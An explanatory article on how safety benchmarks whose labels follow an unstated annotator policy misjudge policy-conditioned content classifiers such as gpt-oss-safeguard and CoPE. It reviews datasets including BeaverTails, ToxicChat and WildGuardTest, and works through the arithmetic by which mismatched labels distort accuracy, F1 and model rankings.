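# When a safety benchmark's labels follow a different policy from the one the classifier is told to enforce

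## What a policy-conditioned classifier does and how it is scored

A safety classifier is a model that judges whether a piece of content, such as a forum post or a question typed to a chatbot, breaks a set of rules. Social platforms use these models to pick out posts for removal or human review. Companies also run them on a chatbot's incoming requests and its answers, so they can catch problems when the chatbot's own safety training fails.

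Developers usually test a safety classifier on a benchmark, a fixed set of items that people have labelled safe or unsafe. They run the classifier on every item and count how often its output matches the label. This count is meaningful only if the labels and the classifier follow the same rules. A newer type of classifier follows written rules from whoever deploys it, who can change them while the benchmark's labels stay fixed. When the rules and a label disagree, the classifier loses points for following the rules correctly.

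### Fixed taxonomies and supplied policies

The older design is the fixed-taxonomy classifier, which is trained on one set of harm categories that its operator cannot replace while the model is in use. To build one, a developer collects thousands of examples, has people label them under some policy, and trains the model to reproduce the labels. The model is never given the text of the policy. As OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) explains, it has to infer the rules from what the unsafe examples have in common and how they differ from the safe ones.

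Meta's Llama Guard is a well-known case. According to Mozilla.ai's documentation page *Llama Guard*, each call wraps the text in a template that lists 14 hazard categories, from violent crimes to the abuse of code interpreters. The categories come from MLCommons, an industry consortium. The model then generates "safe", or "unsafe" followed by the codes of the categories it finds. Editing the list in the prompt may not be enough to change the rules the model applies. *CoPE* (Chakrabarti, Willner and colleagues, 2025) classes Llama Guard 3 and Google's ShieldGemma as fixed-taxonomy models, because such models do well within the definitions they learned in training and adapt poorly to policies outside them.

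Many operators need rules that no general taxonomy contains. In one of OpenAI's examples, a video-game forum may want to find posts about cheating in the game. Two platforms that care about the same harm can also set different limits on it, and Chakrabarti and colleagues point out that one policy may forbid content that another permits or even promotes. The rules also change, and each change to a fixed-taxonomy classifier requires new labelled examples and another training run. *LPG* (2026), a paper on models that screen chatbot traffic, observes that operators' constraints change faster than any retraining cycle.

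A policy-conditioned classifier takes an item *x* and the text of a policy *P* and computes *f*(*P*, *x*), whereas a fixed-taxonomy classifier computes *f*(*x*) from the item alone. If *P* changes, the right answer for the same *x* may change too. *AdaGuard* (2026), which describes a classifier for the behaviour of AI agents, treats *P* as an ordered list of rules. Each rule has an identifier that has meaning only within that policy, so rule 3 in one operator's list may be unrelated to rule 3 in another's. The target policy is the one an operator gives the classifier to enforce.

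Ponak wrote in *Welcoming Mistral's Shieldstral to the ROOST Model Community*, in the summer of 2026, that the vast majority of downloadable safety models released that year, or that had joined the collection kept by the nonprofit ROOST, could adapt to an operator's policy. But fixed classifiers are cheaper to run, and OpenAI concedes that one trained on tens of thousands of good examples can outperform its own policy-reading model.

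### How the policy goes in and what comes out

That policy-reading model is gpt-oss-safeguard, which OpenAI released in October 2025 in two sizes. The operator puts the policy in the system message, which holds the operator's instructions, and the item in the user message. OpenAI's *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) recommends a policy in four parts: an instruction on what to do and how to answer, definitions of the key terms, criteria that separate violating from permitted content, and short examples of borderline cases. The guide suggests an optimal length of 400 to 600 tokens (word fragments), though the model can handle policies of around 10,000. It also advises policy writers to avoid words like "generally" and "usually", and to state which rule takes precedence when two conflict.

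Given those two inputs, gpt-oss-safeguard writes out its reasoning about how the policy applies to the item, then gives a verdict in whatever format the policy specifies. The verdict can be a bare 0 or 1, or a structured record with the rules violated and a sentence or two of justification. A moderator who doubts a verdict can check the reasoning for the clause that decided it. However, OpenAI's *Technical Report* (2025) warns that the reasoning can include hallucinated content, including language that does not reflect the policy in the prompt, so the moderator can't fully rely on it.

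CoPE (Content Policy Evaluator), built by the company Zentropi, does the same job. The first version has 9 billion parameters and outputs a single token, 0 or 1. According to Zentropi's *CoPE-B-A4B*, the documentation for the second generation, the prompt consists of one line asking whether the content meets the criteria for any label in the policy, followed by the policy and the content. The model returns no explanation. To make CoPE depend on the policy text, Chakrabarti and colleagues trained it on identical content with opposite labels under different policies, so that a general sense of what looks harmful would not be enough to get the answers right.

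A one-token answer is attractive because it is fast. The first CoPE answers in under 200 milliseconds on one data-centre graphics processor, and a platform that checks every post cannot wait for paragraphs of reasoning. Zentropi's *Meet CoPE-B-S1* (October 2026) describes a newer version that generates no tokens. The software takes the answers to several policy questions directly from the single pass in which the model processes its input. Ponak, Hunsberger and Jonak (2026), in *Welcoming Musubi's PolicyLM, and a Guide to Choosing Open Safety Models*, describe a similar model as fast enough for live chat.

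Both designs can be scored the same way, since each gives a verdict on an item under a policy. When a verdict disagrees with a benchmark label, an investigator trying to find out why can inspect some reasoning from gpt-oss-safeguard, but with CoPE has only the policy and the item.

An operator can start from an existing policy instead of writing one from scratch. OpenAI's *Helping developers build safer AI experiences for teens* (2026) introduced a set of policies, formatted as prompts, on subjects such as graphic violence and age-restricted goods. OpenAI urges developers to adapt them to their own products. Two operators who start with the same model and the same policy may therefore end up enforcing different rules, in which case no single label for a borderline item can be right for both.

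An LLM judge is a large language model that developers use to grade or label text, often another model's output. It works like a policy-conditioned classifier, but with a rubric in place of the policy. When OpenAI tested the gpt-oss-safeguard models as ordinary chatbots (a use it advises against), it had other language models grade their answers. According to OpenAI's report, an answer passed if it was not unsafe under the relevant OpenAI policy, so the policy was the rubric. Other judges grade helpfulness or factual accuracy, and they too can be given one set of criteria while the labels used to check them follow another.

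### Counting right and wrong answers

Annotators are the people who label a dataset, though in recent datasets some or all of them may be models. Their instructions are called the annotation guidelines. The labels that a scorer treats as correct are called the ground truth, although they record only what the annotators decided.

Suppose the video-game forum has 100 posts and annotators have marked 20 of them as breaking the rule on cheating. The classifier flags 25 posts, 16 of which are among the annotators' 20.

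| | Ground truth: violates | Ground truth: does not violate |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier flags the post | 16 (true positives) | 9 (false positives) |
| Classifier passes the post | 4 (false negatives) | 71 (true negatives) |

Accuracy is the share of all posts on which the classifier and the ground truth agree, here (16 + 71) / 100, or 87%. Precision is the share of flagged posts that violate the rule according to the ground truth, here 16 / 25, or 64%. Recall is the share of violating posts that the classifier flags, here 16 / 20, or 80%. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), here about 71%.

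Accuracy is simpler than F1, but it can mislead on this test because 80 of the 100 posts are innocent. A classifier that never flagged anything would be 80% accurate, yet it would miss every violation and have a recall of zero. F1 leaves out the true negatives (it equals 2 × 16 / (2 × 16 + 9 + 4)), so correctly passing a large number of easy innocent posts cannot raise it.

Some tests require more than a yes-or-no answer. *SafePyramid* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026) gives a model a conversation and a policy of many rules, and the model must identify the exact set of rules that the conversation violates. An answer that misses one rule or adds one counts as a failure. GPT-5.5, the best of the 15 models tested, got the full set right in 54.0% of cases at the easiest of three levels.

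All of these measures take the ground truth as given, so a score depends as much on how well the rules behind the labels match the rules the classifier follows as on the quality of the model. Zentropi's results on drug content are an example in which the labels follow the supplied policies and a classifier follows something else. Llama Guard 4 had a recall of 0.90 and a precision of 0.39, and ShieldGemma had a recall of 1.0 and a precision of 0.42. Most of what they flagged was allowed under the policies in the test. Zentropi attributes these two models' weak results to their built-in taxonomies, which are probably a large part of the cause. They can't be the whole cause, because GPT-5-mini, a general model that can follow a written policy, reached a precision of 0.49 on the same items, while Claude Opus 4.6 reached 0.78. The sample also looks small, since the recall figures are consistent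 with about 30 violating items, which is too few to separate models with similar scores.

### A right answer marked wrong

In the reverse situation, the classifier follows the target policy but the labels do not. Suppose an operator runs a chatbot for a health service. Its target policy forbids help with making or selling illegal drugs but allows harm-reduction questions, which come from people who want to make drug use less dangerous, whether or not they intend to stop. The operator tests a policy-conditioned classifier on a public benchmark whose annotators marked every question about illegal drugs as unsafe.

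One item in the benchmark asks how to check a pill for fentanyl. The target policy plainly allows this, so the classifier outputs 0. The benchmark label is "unsafe", so the scorer counts a false negative and the classifier's recall goes down. A cruder model that flags any mention of drugs, whatever the policy in its prompt, gets a true positive on the same item. If there are enough such items, the cruder model scores higher, and an operator who chooses by score picks the model that ignores the policy. Ponak describes the same problem, in which a model can do well on a safety benchmark because its built-in judgement happens to match the evaluator's rules, then fail as soon as custom rules depart from that judgement.

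The operator may have no easy way to notice that a benchmark's labels follow a different policy. Chakrabarti and colleagues found that most public benchmarks either do not disclose their annotators' guidelines or give very thin ones, such as an instruction to label hate speech with no definition of it. The labels still follow some rule in practice, which we call the unstated annotator policy. Chakrabarti and colleagues conclude that testing a policy-conditioned classifier requires ground truth that depends on the policy as well as the content. Policy-matched ground truth is the set of labels produced by applying the target policy to each item.

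The fentanyl question is an example of policy mismatch, where a benchmark label is right under the annotators' policy but wrong under the target policy. A label error is a label that is wrong under the annotators' own policy, as when a tired annotator marks a question about where to buy cocaine as safe even though the guidelines treat every drug question as unsafe. Careful annotators following the same guidelines would correct that label, but they would all still mark the fentanyl question unsafe, as the guidelines require.

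Correcting label errors in a dataset does not remove policy mismatch, and can occasionally add to it. If the tired annotator had marked the fentanyl question as safe, the label would have been an error under the dataset's policy but would have matched the target policy, so correcting it would have created a mismatch. In the count table, label errors, policy mismatches and classifier mistakes all appear as disagreements between output and label. Somebody has to read each item against both sets of rules to tell which it is.

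How clearly a label can be called wrong depends on what the annotators were asked to do. In *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021) distinguish prescriptive annotation, in which annotators apply one belief set down in the guidelines, from descriptive annotation, in which they give their own judgement. A prescriptive label can be checked against the written rule, but an unusual descriptive label may be a slip or an honest opinion, and the two are hard to tell apart. Röttger and colleagues argue that a company that wants a model to apply its content policy needs prescriptive labels. Those labels must also be made under that policy. In the drug example, the health service would have the wrong labels for its test even if the annotators had applied their one rule perfectly.

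## How safety datasets come to contain an unstated policy

People who build a safety dataset have to decide which texts to collect, which harms to list, whom to hire as annotators, what to tell them, how to settle disagreements and how to reduce their answers to a single safe-or-unsafe label. Each decision settles some borderline cases. Together the decisions amount to a content policy, even if nobody set out to write one, as is usually the case, or has written it down in one place.

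### From raw text to a released label

The choice of texts determines which borderline cases a dataset contains. *BeaverTails* (Ji, Liu and colleagues, 2023) started from questions that people had written to provoke chatbots, some of them from a collection released by Anthropic, and had a small language model answer each one several times. In its first release of 30,207 question-and-answer pairs, 57% are unsafe. *ToxicChat* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2023) sampled what visitors typed to a public demo of the Vicuna chatbot over two weeks in spring 2023, and about 7% of those prompts are toxic.

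The filter that selects prompts for human review can also assign labels. Lin and colleagues ran their prompts through Perspective API, Google's toxicity scorer, and marked everything below a low cutoff as non-toxic without showing it to a person. In the first round this covered 4,668 of 7,599 prompts. *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* (Markov, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) notes that Perspective defines toxicity as a rude or unreasonable comment that is likely to drive people out of a discussion. That definition suits comment sections better than it suits harmful requests that are politely worded, such as one for bomb-making instructions. The effect is probably small, because the filter missed only one of 48 toxic prompts in a trial sample, and Lin and colleagues scored models only on the human-labelled part. But the whole file still combines labels made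 under two different rules.

The next step is to choose a list of harms. Markov and colleagues, who built OpenAI's moderation model, used five: sexual content, hateful content, violence, self-harm and harassment. *AEGIS* (Ghosh, Varshney and colleagues, 2024) compared the lists behind OpenAI's tool, Perspective and Llama Guard, kept the overlapping categories, partly to simplify evaluation, and added others, including profanity and threats from Perspective's list. *BELLS-O* (2026), a test of tools that supervise chatbots, found existing lists either too fine-grained, with over 50 categories, or too incomplete, and drew up 11 categories of its own. Unless the instructions include a catch-all category, an item that fits no category is labelled safe, even if an operator would object to it.

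A category name doesn't settle most borderline cases, so annotators need instructions. Markov and colleagues found that when the instructions are imprecise, annotators have to rely on their own judgement. They held regular sessions on cases where the annotators and OpenAI's auditors disagreed, then added definitions and examples to the instructions. After enough of these sessions, much of the policy the annotators apply is in the long instructions and in their memory of the discussions, and the short public list of categories describes it only roughly.

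Annotators' backgrounds matter most where the instructions leave the answer open. In *Automatic Evaluation and Moderation of Open-domain Dialogue Systems* (2021), seven people in the United States, Europe and Asia judged chatbot replies to toxic messages. Their guideline deliberately had no examples, and one criterion was whether a corporate chatbot could give the reply. Their agreement score was only 0.1, which the researchers attributed to cultural differences over things like swearing.

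Ji and colleagues instead hired people who already agreed with them. About 200 candidates took a test, and the 70 they hired had matched the research team's answers at least 90% of the time. Even so, the team rejected every batch for the first two weeks. Over two months, agreement in the quality checks rose from 60–70% to around 90%, partly because the team had split one broad question about harm into 14 narrower ones. This is good practice for consistency, but it also means that the annotators picked up the team's views on subjects such as gun control and marijuana legalisation in near-daily exchanges, and the printed instructions probably contain only part of what they learned.

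An annotator can also be a model that applies someone else's policy. *WildGuard* (Rao, Han and colleagues, 2024) used labels from OpenAI's moderation tool for 1,888 real chatbot prompts in its training data. A classifier trained on those prompts learns some of OpenAI's policy, even though the classifier's developers never wrote that policy down.

When several people label the same item, the dataset's creators have to combine their answers into one label. Rao and colleagues used the majority label from three annotators and dropped items on which no two agreed, so their test set is missing some of the hardest cases. Lin and colleagues had two people review each prompt and resolved conflicts through discussion. A single released label does not show whether the annotators were unanimous, which an operator would want to know about a borderline item.

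The last step is to reduce the labels to safe or unsafe. Ghosh and colleagues gave their annotators a category called Needs Caution for ambiguous items, and 148 of the 1,199 items in their test set have it. The share of the test set that is unsafe is 53% if these items count as safe and 66% if they count as unsafe. Ghosh and colleagues trained a "permissive" model on the first reading and a "defensive" model on the second. Someone who downloads a version of the data with only two labels may not know that anyone made this choice.

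### Six common test sets

The sets below appear again and again in evaluations of safety classifiers. They differ even in what the label is about.

| Test set | What the label judges | Published instructions | Annotators and voting | Size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI moderation set | One text | Category definitions with exceptions | Hired annotators, with audits by OpenAI | 1,680 texts |
| ToxicChat | The user's first message | Reference to an earlier taxonomy of offensive language | Four of the researchers; votes and discussion | 10,166 prompts |
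| BeaverTails | Question and answer together | Full text, 14 categories | 70 crowdworkers; one per pair at first, 3.34 on average later | 30,207 pairs, then 99,734 |
| Aegis 1.0 | The whole dialogue | Guidelines in an appendix | 12 annotators; at least three per item | About 26,500 items, 1,199 in the test set |
| WildGuardTest | Prompt and response separately, plus refusal | Full text with worked examples | Crowdworkers; majority of three | 5,299 labels on about 1,770 exchanges |
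| XSTest | The prompt | Types of safe prompt and unsafe contrasts | The type of prompt fixes the label | 449 answered prompts in the WildGuard version |

OpenAI's set is the oldest. *New and improved content moderation tooling* (2022) announced its release, and according to OpenAI's *omni moderation information for developers*, the company still used the set to test the moderation model it released in September 2024. The texts come from the public web and from language models, because OpenAI could not share its users' traffic. Markov and colleagues explain some of the labeling rules as well as listing the categories. They treat sex education, hate speech quoted for commentary, and neutral depictions of violence as acceptable. They separate two grades of sexual content by whether the acts would be illegal in real life, mostly under United States law. A careful reader can predict many of the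 labels from these rules, although the paper describes the annotators' full instructions without printing them.

ToxicChat gives readers much less information about its labelling policy. Lin and colleagues based the labels on definitions from a 2019 paper by Zampieri and others, which classifies language by whether it is offensive and whom it targets. During the first round of labelling, they noticed prompts that used harmless-looking text to trick the chatbot into producing toxic output. They decided to label these jailbreaks as toxic and give them an extra label. That was sensible for a chatbot, but it does not obviously follow from the borrowed definitions, since a jailbreak need not offend anyone. The four annotators agreed on 96% of 720 trial prompts. That figure is less impressive than it sounds, because two people who each marked 7% of the prompts as toxic at random would agree on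 about 87%.

Ji and colleagues published the labeling instructions for BeaverTails, and some of the rules are hard to guess from the category names. Encouraging users to join demonstrations falls under violence and incitement. A strong opinion on a political topic counts as unsafe, and the examples of controversial topics include eating dog meat. An accurate statistic about a disadvantaged group can also count as unsafe if the answer presents it without caution. An operator can read the instructions in a few minutes and decide which labels to distrust.

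The second BeaverTails release lists each annotator's label separately and leaves users to combine them. It has 333,963 entries for 99,734 distinct pairs because several annotators labelled each pair. Annotators agreed on safe or unsafe about 82% of the time, so some pairs probably have both labels.

Aegis labels each dialogue as a whole. In one published example, a user asks how to ship a bomb to a friend without getting caught, and the model replies with rambling suggestions. The labels are "illegal weapons" and "criminal planning", with no indication of whether they apply to the question, the answer or both. When Rao and colleagues tested classifiers on Aegis, they used only the 359 prompt-only items.

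For WildGuardTest, Rao and colleagues asked annotators separately whether the prompt is harmful, whether the response is a refusal, and whether the response is harmful. The printed instructions list kinds of harm, from hate speech to copyright violations, and work through examples. They end with a catch-all under which annotators mark anything "harmful by common sense" even if it fits no category. Labels given under this clause depend on the judgment of three crowdworkers, with no written rule behind them. Rao and colleagues then had GPT-4 label the set and inspected the mismatches by hand. Their published prompt for using GPT-4 as a classifier is just as open. It has GPT-4 decide whether the request should be answered "according to reasonable AI assistant policies" but does not include a policy.

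XSTest, which Röttger and others published in 2024, tests whether classifiers and chatbots overreact to alarming words. Its safe prompts belong to ten types, including homonyms (such as "killing" a Python process, which means stopping a program), definitions, historical events and the private details of fictional characters. Each prompt's label follows from its type, so the policy is that every prompt of these types is harmless. Few operators would object to the Python question, but a service for young children might well object to some of the historical ones. Rao and colleagues extended the set with model answers and collected labels for them under the WildGuardTest instructions.

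### How much of the rule is public

Chakrabarti and colleagues give no count to support their finding about undisclosed and thin guidelines. They add that, of the seven harms they tested, only hate speech and toxicity had outside datasets with disclosed guidelines. The other five were sexual content, self-harm, harassment, violent threats and drug sales.

Chakrabarti and colleagues' complaint holds up better as a criticism of vague guidelines than of missing ones, at least for the sets in the table. Taken literally, it is too strong, because the BeaverTails instructions were public two years earlier and cover sexual content, self-harm and drugs. But the whole entry for self-harm consists of suicide, self-mutilation and thinking of taking drugs. It doesn't help an annotator decide how to label a message from a user who describes past self-harm and asks how to explain the scars to a new partner.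 Chakrabarti and colleagues required policies clear enough for independent readers to reach nearly the same labels, and an entry like this would hardly meet that standard.

Some of the missing information will remain unavailable. Chakrabarti and colleagues point out that platforms rarely release the test sets they use internally. Even developers who publish their categories often withhold the severity data behind their enforcement thresholds, which determine what the categories mean in practice.

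### Four kinds of mismatch

A label from any of these datasets can be wrong under an operator's target policy because the dataset and the policy differ in threshold, scope, unit or context.

In a threshold mismatch, both rules cover the same harm but draw the line in different places. The fentanyl question was an example, where the annotators applied the stricter rule. BeaverTails may contain many more. Under its instructions, an answer to a prejudiced question is unsafe unless it rebuts, opposes or discourages the prejudice. An answer that changes the subject is therefore unsafe under those instructions, but a forum that bans only insults and threats would allow it.

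Annotators can also be more lenient than the policy the classifier is told to enforce. The BeaverTails instructions include an answer that describes the events of January 6th, 2021 as a presidential election in Ukraine, and class it as safe because the mistake has no bearing on safety, law or morality. The same answer would violate the policy of a news service that forbids false statements about public events.

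Scope mismatches come from the benchmark's category list. OpenAI's 2022 taxonomy has no fraud category, so a request for help forging invoices would count as acceptable unless it also contained something the taxonomy covers, such as a threat. If a bank's policy prohibits fraud, its classifier should flag that request, but the flag would count as a false positive. A benchmark can also prohibit content that the policy allows. Aegis has a profanity category, for example, but a gaming forum for adults may allow swearing.

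A classifier's score depends on whether the labels apply to the prompt, the response or the two together. In one example from the WildGuardTest instructions, a user who is starving themselves asks how to convince their parents that they are eating, and the model refuses and recommends a medical professional. The prompt is harmful, but the response is not. If an operator wants to screen a chatbot's answers but uses the prompt's label as the ground truth, a classifier that correctly passes this answer is scored as having made a false negative. BeaverTails gives each question and answer a single joint label, so a dangerous question can be part of a pair labeled safe if the answer is good. This makes its labels a poor guide for an operator who wants to stop dangerous questions before the chatbot sees them.

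Context mismatches concern exceptions, such as those for quotation, education or fiction. Markov and colleagues note that "I will kill you" gets the violence label in their data, although it might be unobjectionable in a story. That label would be wrong for a fiction-writing service that allows violent dialogue, and others like it probably would be too. A mismatch can also arise when the dataset has an exception that the service's policy lacks. For example, OpenAI's labels allow sex education, which a service for small children may forbid.

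One item can have several of these problems at once, and some are easier to find than others. Comparing the two category lists reveals most scope mismatches, and the dataset's paper normally states the unit. Finding differences in threshold and context usually requires reading the annotators' instructions, where they exist, and then many of the items.

### What happens when datasets are merged

Evaluators often pool several test sets to cover more harms and report fewer numbers, which puts labels made under different rules into one column. *Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026) pools seven sets with unusual care. Four are BeaverTails, XSTest, WildGuard and Aegis. The others are Ethics, which labels everyday actions as moral or immoral; ToxiGen, which contains statements about social groups; and ToxiChat, a 2021 collection of Reddit-derived dialogues that is unrelated to ToxicChat.

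Hu took 198 to 200 items from each dataset, split about evenly between harmful and benign, and converted every label to "flag" or "do not flag" by a fixed rule. The rule flags a BeaverTails item if it is labeled with any of the 14 harm categories, and an Ethics item if the action is labeled immoral. ToxiGen items have human toxicity scores from 1 to 5, so Hu flagged those scored 4 or 5, did not flag those scored 1 or 2, and excluded those scored 3.

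The general-purpose models in the test were given the same instruction with every item, whichever set it came from. Nothing indicated that an unkind but legal act should count as a violation if the item came from Ethics, or that a partisan remark should if it came from BeaverTails. The pooled leaderboard does not show these differences between the sets, but Hu discloses them in *Safety-Flag*. Hu reports separate results for each set, describes the sets as encoding different notions of unsafe content, and leaves Ethics out of the comparison of dedicated safety classifiers because those classifiers are not meant for moral judgement.

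Hu also checked the converted labels by having GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 relabel 150 items, 25 from each set except ToxiGen, without seeing the existing labels. Their agreement with the existing labels, measured by kappa, was 0.89 and 0.87 respectively. Kappa corrects for chance agreement, and a value of 1 means perfect agreement. This is good evidence that the conversion did not mix up the labels and that most of them match what a capable model would give items of that type.

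The judges' agreement with the labels was weaker on Aegis than overall. The kappas there were 0.68 for GPT-5.5 and 0.61 for Claude, while the two judges agreed with each other at 0.91. If the 25 Aegis items were split as evenly as possible between flag and do-not-flag, GPT-5.5 rejected four of the labels and Claude rejected the same four and one more, which is half of all the labels each judge rejected in the audit. These disagreements must then all have run in the same direction, although the figures don't show whether the judges were stricter or more lenient than the annotators. Random labelling errors would more likely have gone both ways. A threshold mismatch would produce this pattern, and so might labels that apply to a whole dialogue. With so few items it could still be chance, and somebody would have to read the five items to find out.

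High agreement on the other sets also does not mean that they share a policy. The judges saw 25 items from BeaverTails and 25 different items from WildGuard, so they could agree with nearly all the labels in both samples even if the two sets of annotators would have disagreed about the same text. To test for a shared policy, Hu would have needed to have the same items labelled under each dataset's guidelines.

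## What a policy mismatch does to accuracy and F1

As the fentanyl question showed, when labels are mismatched, a classifier loses points for following the target policy and gains points for following the annotators' rule. For yes-or-no labels, a short calculation gives the size of both effects and shows when a worse classifier will score higher than a better one.

### The accuracy formula

The mismatch rate *m* is the share of items whose benchmark label differs from the correct label under the target policy, whether the cause is threshold, scope, unit or context. A classifier's true accuracy is the share of all items it labels correctly under the target policy, and *a_D* is the same share among the mismatched items only.

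On the items that match, the benchmark label is correct and the classifier gets exactly the points it deserves. On a mismatched item there are only two possible answers, and the benchmark has the wrong one. A classifier that answers correctly loses the point, and a classifier that answers wrongly gains it. The benchmark therefore records an accuracy of 1 − *a_D* on these items where the true figure is *a_D*. The difference is 1 − 2*a_D*, and it applies to a share *m* of the items, so

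benchmark accuracy = true accuracy + *m*(1 − 2*a_D*)

A perfect policy follower has a true accuracy of 1 and an *a_D* of 1, so it scores 1 − *m* and could score higher only by making mistakes. A model that applies the annotators' rule gets every mismatched item wrong under the policy, so its *a_D* is 0 and its score is *m* higher than its true accuracy. If a model gets half of the mismatched items right, its gains and losses cancel, and its score equals its true accuracy by coincidence.

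Researchers in medicine and remote sensing have long studied the same arithmetic because their reference labels are often wrong too. *Challenges in the real world use of classification accuracy metrics* (Foody, 2023) simulated a classifier that is right 80% of the time and scored it against labels that are 10% wrong. Its apparent accuracy was 74% when its mistakes were unrelated to the label errors, and 90% when it repeated all the label errors. The formula gives both figures, with *a_D* at 0.8 in the first case and 0 in the second.

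Something similar may happen when a developer trains and tests a safety model on data labelled under one set of guidelines. *Towards Policy-Adaptive Image Guardrail* (2026) reports that the image classifier QwenGuard scores 84.6 on its own benchmark but 43.6 and 36.0 on others, and attributes the gap to overfitting to the annotation style and policy assumptions of its training data.

### The drug benchmark in numbers

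Suppose the health service from the earlier example tests its classifier on 1,000 prompts. Its policy prohibits 200 of them, such as questions about making or selling illegal drugs. Another 100 are harm-reduction questions, which the policy allows but the benchmark marks as unsafe. The other 700 have nothing to do with drugs, and both the policy and the benchmark treat them as safe. The mismatch rate is 0.10.

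The service compares two models. One follows the policy perfectly and flags the 200 violations. The other, a drug filter, ignores the policy and flags all 300 prompts about drugs.

| Model | Labels used for scoring | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy follower | Benchmark | 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.80 |
| Drug filter | Benchmark | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Policy follower | Target policy | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
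| Drug filter | Target policy | 0.90 | 0.67 | 1.00 | 0.80 |

The two models swap accuracy and F1 when the labels change. The scorer now counts the 100 disputed prompts as the filter's false positives instead of the follower's false negatives, so the 0.67 is now the filter's precision rather than the follower's recall. If the service relied on the benchmark's figures, it would deploy the filter and block every user who asks how to test a pill.

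F1 falls by 20 points where accuracy falls by 10, because F1 doesn't count the 700 easy prompts. The rarer violations are, the more a given number of mismatches lowers F1. If only 50 of the 1,000 prompts broke the policy and the benchmark still labeled 100 harm-reduction questions as unsafe, the perfect follower's accuracy would still be 0.90, but its F1 would be 0.50. With 500 violations, its F1 would be 0.91.

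Precision and recall show the direction of the mismatch. The next table gives the perfect follower's scores when 200 of 1,000 prompts break the target policy and 100 labels are mismatched.

| Direction of mismatch | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annotators stricter: 100 allowed prompts marked unsafe | 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.80 |
| Annotators more lenient: 100 violations marked safe | 0.90 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.67 |
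| 50 mismatches each way | 0.90 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 |

When the annotators are stricter than the policy, a classifier that follows the policy appears to miss violations. When they are more lenient, as when a bank's policy bans fraud but its benchmark has no fraud category, the classifier appears to raise false alarms. If the mismatch runs in both directions, it appears to make both kinds of error, as a mediocre classifier would.

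These patterns are weak evidence of a policy mismatch. A classifier that really does miss a third of all violations can have the same precision of 1.00 and recall of 0.67 as one that follows its policy perfectly but is scored against labels from a different policy.

### When the worse classifier scores higher

The drug filter is an extreme case, since it gets every mismatched item wrong. The ranking can also reverse between two models that both make some use of the policy. Suppose classifier A is truly better than classifier B. Writing out the accuracy formula for each and comparing the results shows that A scores lower than B whenever

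true accuracy of A − true accuracy of B < 2*m* × (*a_D* of A − *a_D* of B)

Suppose *m* is 0.10. A has a true accuracy of 0.92 and gets 90% of the mismatched items right, while B has a true accuracy of 0.85 and gets 30% of them right. The true gap of 0.07 is smaller than the right-hand side, 2 × 0.10 × 0.60 = 0.12, so the ranking reverses, and A scores 0.84 on the benchmark while B scores 0.89. A is still more accurate on the 90% of items where the labels are correct, at about 92% against 91%, but this advantage is too small to offset the points A loses by classifying more of the mismatched items correctly.

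The factor of 2 is there because each mismatched item that A gets right and B gets wrong should put A one point ahead but puts it one point behind.

The values of *a_D* can differ by at most 1, so the mismatch can't reverse a lead of more than 2*m* on the benchmark. With 5% of labels mismatched, a model must lead by more than ten percentage points for its first place to be certain from the labels alone.

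POPE, a test of vision models, asks whether a given object appears in a picture, with equal numbers of "yes" and "no" answers. In *RePOPE*, Neuhaus and Hein (2025) had two people relabel it and found errors in 9.3% of the "yes" labels and 1.7% of the "no" labels, or about 5.5% overall. By the rule above, only a lead of about 11 points would be safe, but the 17 models tested were within 3.4 points of each other in accuracy.

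After the corrections, InternVL2.5-26B fell from first to tenth place in average F1, and the larger InternVL2.5-78B rose from twelfth to second. The 26B model had answered "yes" to 54% of the original questions and the 78B model to 44%, so false "yes" labels had favoured the model that answered "yes" more often. The models' precision generally fell and their recall rose, as expected from the table when the original labels have too many positives.

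These were mostly label errors rather than policy mismatches, but both affect the score in the same way. Some of the reordering may also have come from Neuhaus and Hein removing the questions they found ambiguous, including 13.8% of those labelled "yes". Several of the removed questions depended on a disputed rule, such as whether a teddy bear counts as a bear.

Wrong labels don't always change a ranking this much. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) examines a difficult image-recognition benchmark. Accepting additional correct answers raised the best model's accuracy from 62.5% to 70.5%, but the rankings of 103 models before and after the correction still agreed closely, with a Kendall's tau of 0.90, where 1 means an identical order. The formula for binary labels doesn't apply directly, because that test has many possible answers per image. But the likely reason is the one the formula implies,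 that when wrong labels lower every model's score by about the same amount, the order of the models doesn't change.

### Why random noise is less harmful

People who work with imperfect labels often take comfort from a theorem about random noise. Suppose that each label has the same chance *m* of being flipped, whatever the item. The flipped items are then a fair sample of the whole set, so on average a classifier is as accurate on them as anywhere else, and *a_D* equals its true accuracy. Putting that into the formula gives

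expected benchmark accuracy = *m* + (1 − 2*m*) × true accuracy

If *m* is below one half, a classifier with higher true accuracy always has a higher expected score. Diochnos (2026), in *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise*, proves the same relation for error rates and credits it to Angluin and Laird, who proposed this model of noise in 1988. Noise does shrink the expected gap between two classifiers, to 80% of its true size when *m* is 0.10.

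For the drug benchmark, the accuracies compare as follows.

| Labels used for scoring | Policy follower | Drug filter |
|---|---|---|
| Target policy | 1.00 | 0.90 |
| Target policy with 10% of labels flipped at random (expected score) | 0.90 | 0.82 |
| Benchmark with 10% policy mismatch | 0.90 | 1.00 |

The follower's accuracy is 0.90 with either kind of wrong label, so you can't tell from its score which kind the benchmark has. The rival's score does differ between the two kinds.

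The theorem applies to accuracy but not to F1. Suppose 10% of a test's items are violations and noise flips 30% of the labels. A classifier that catches half the violations and raises no false alarms has a true F1 of 0.67, while one that flags everything has a true F1 of 0.18. Against the noisy labels, the first scores about 0.18 and the second about 0.51. Reversing the ranking this way takes a lot of noise, but the possibility is a reason not to rely on the theorem when F1 is the main metric.

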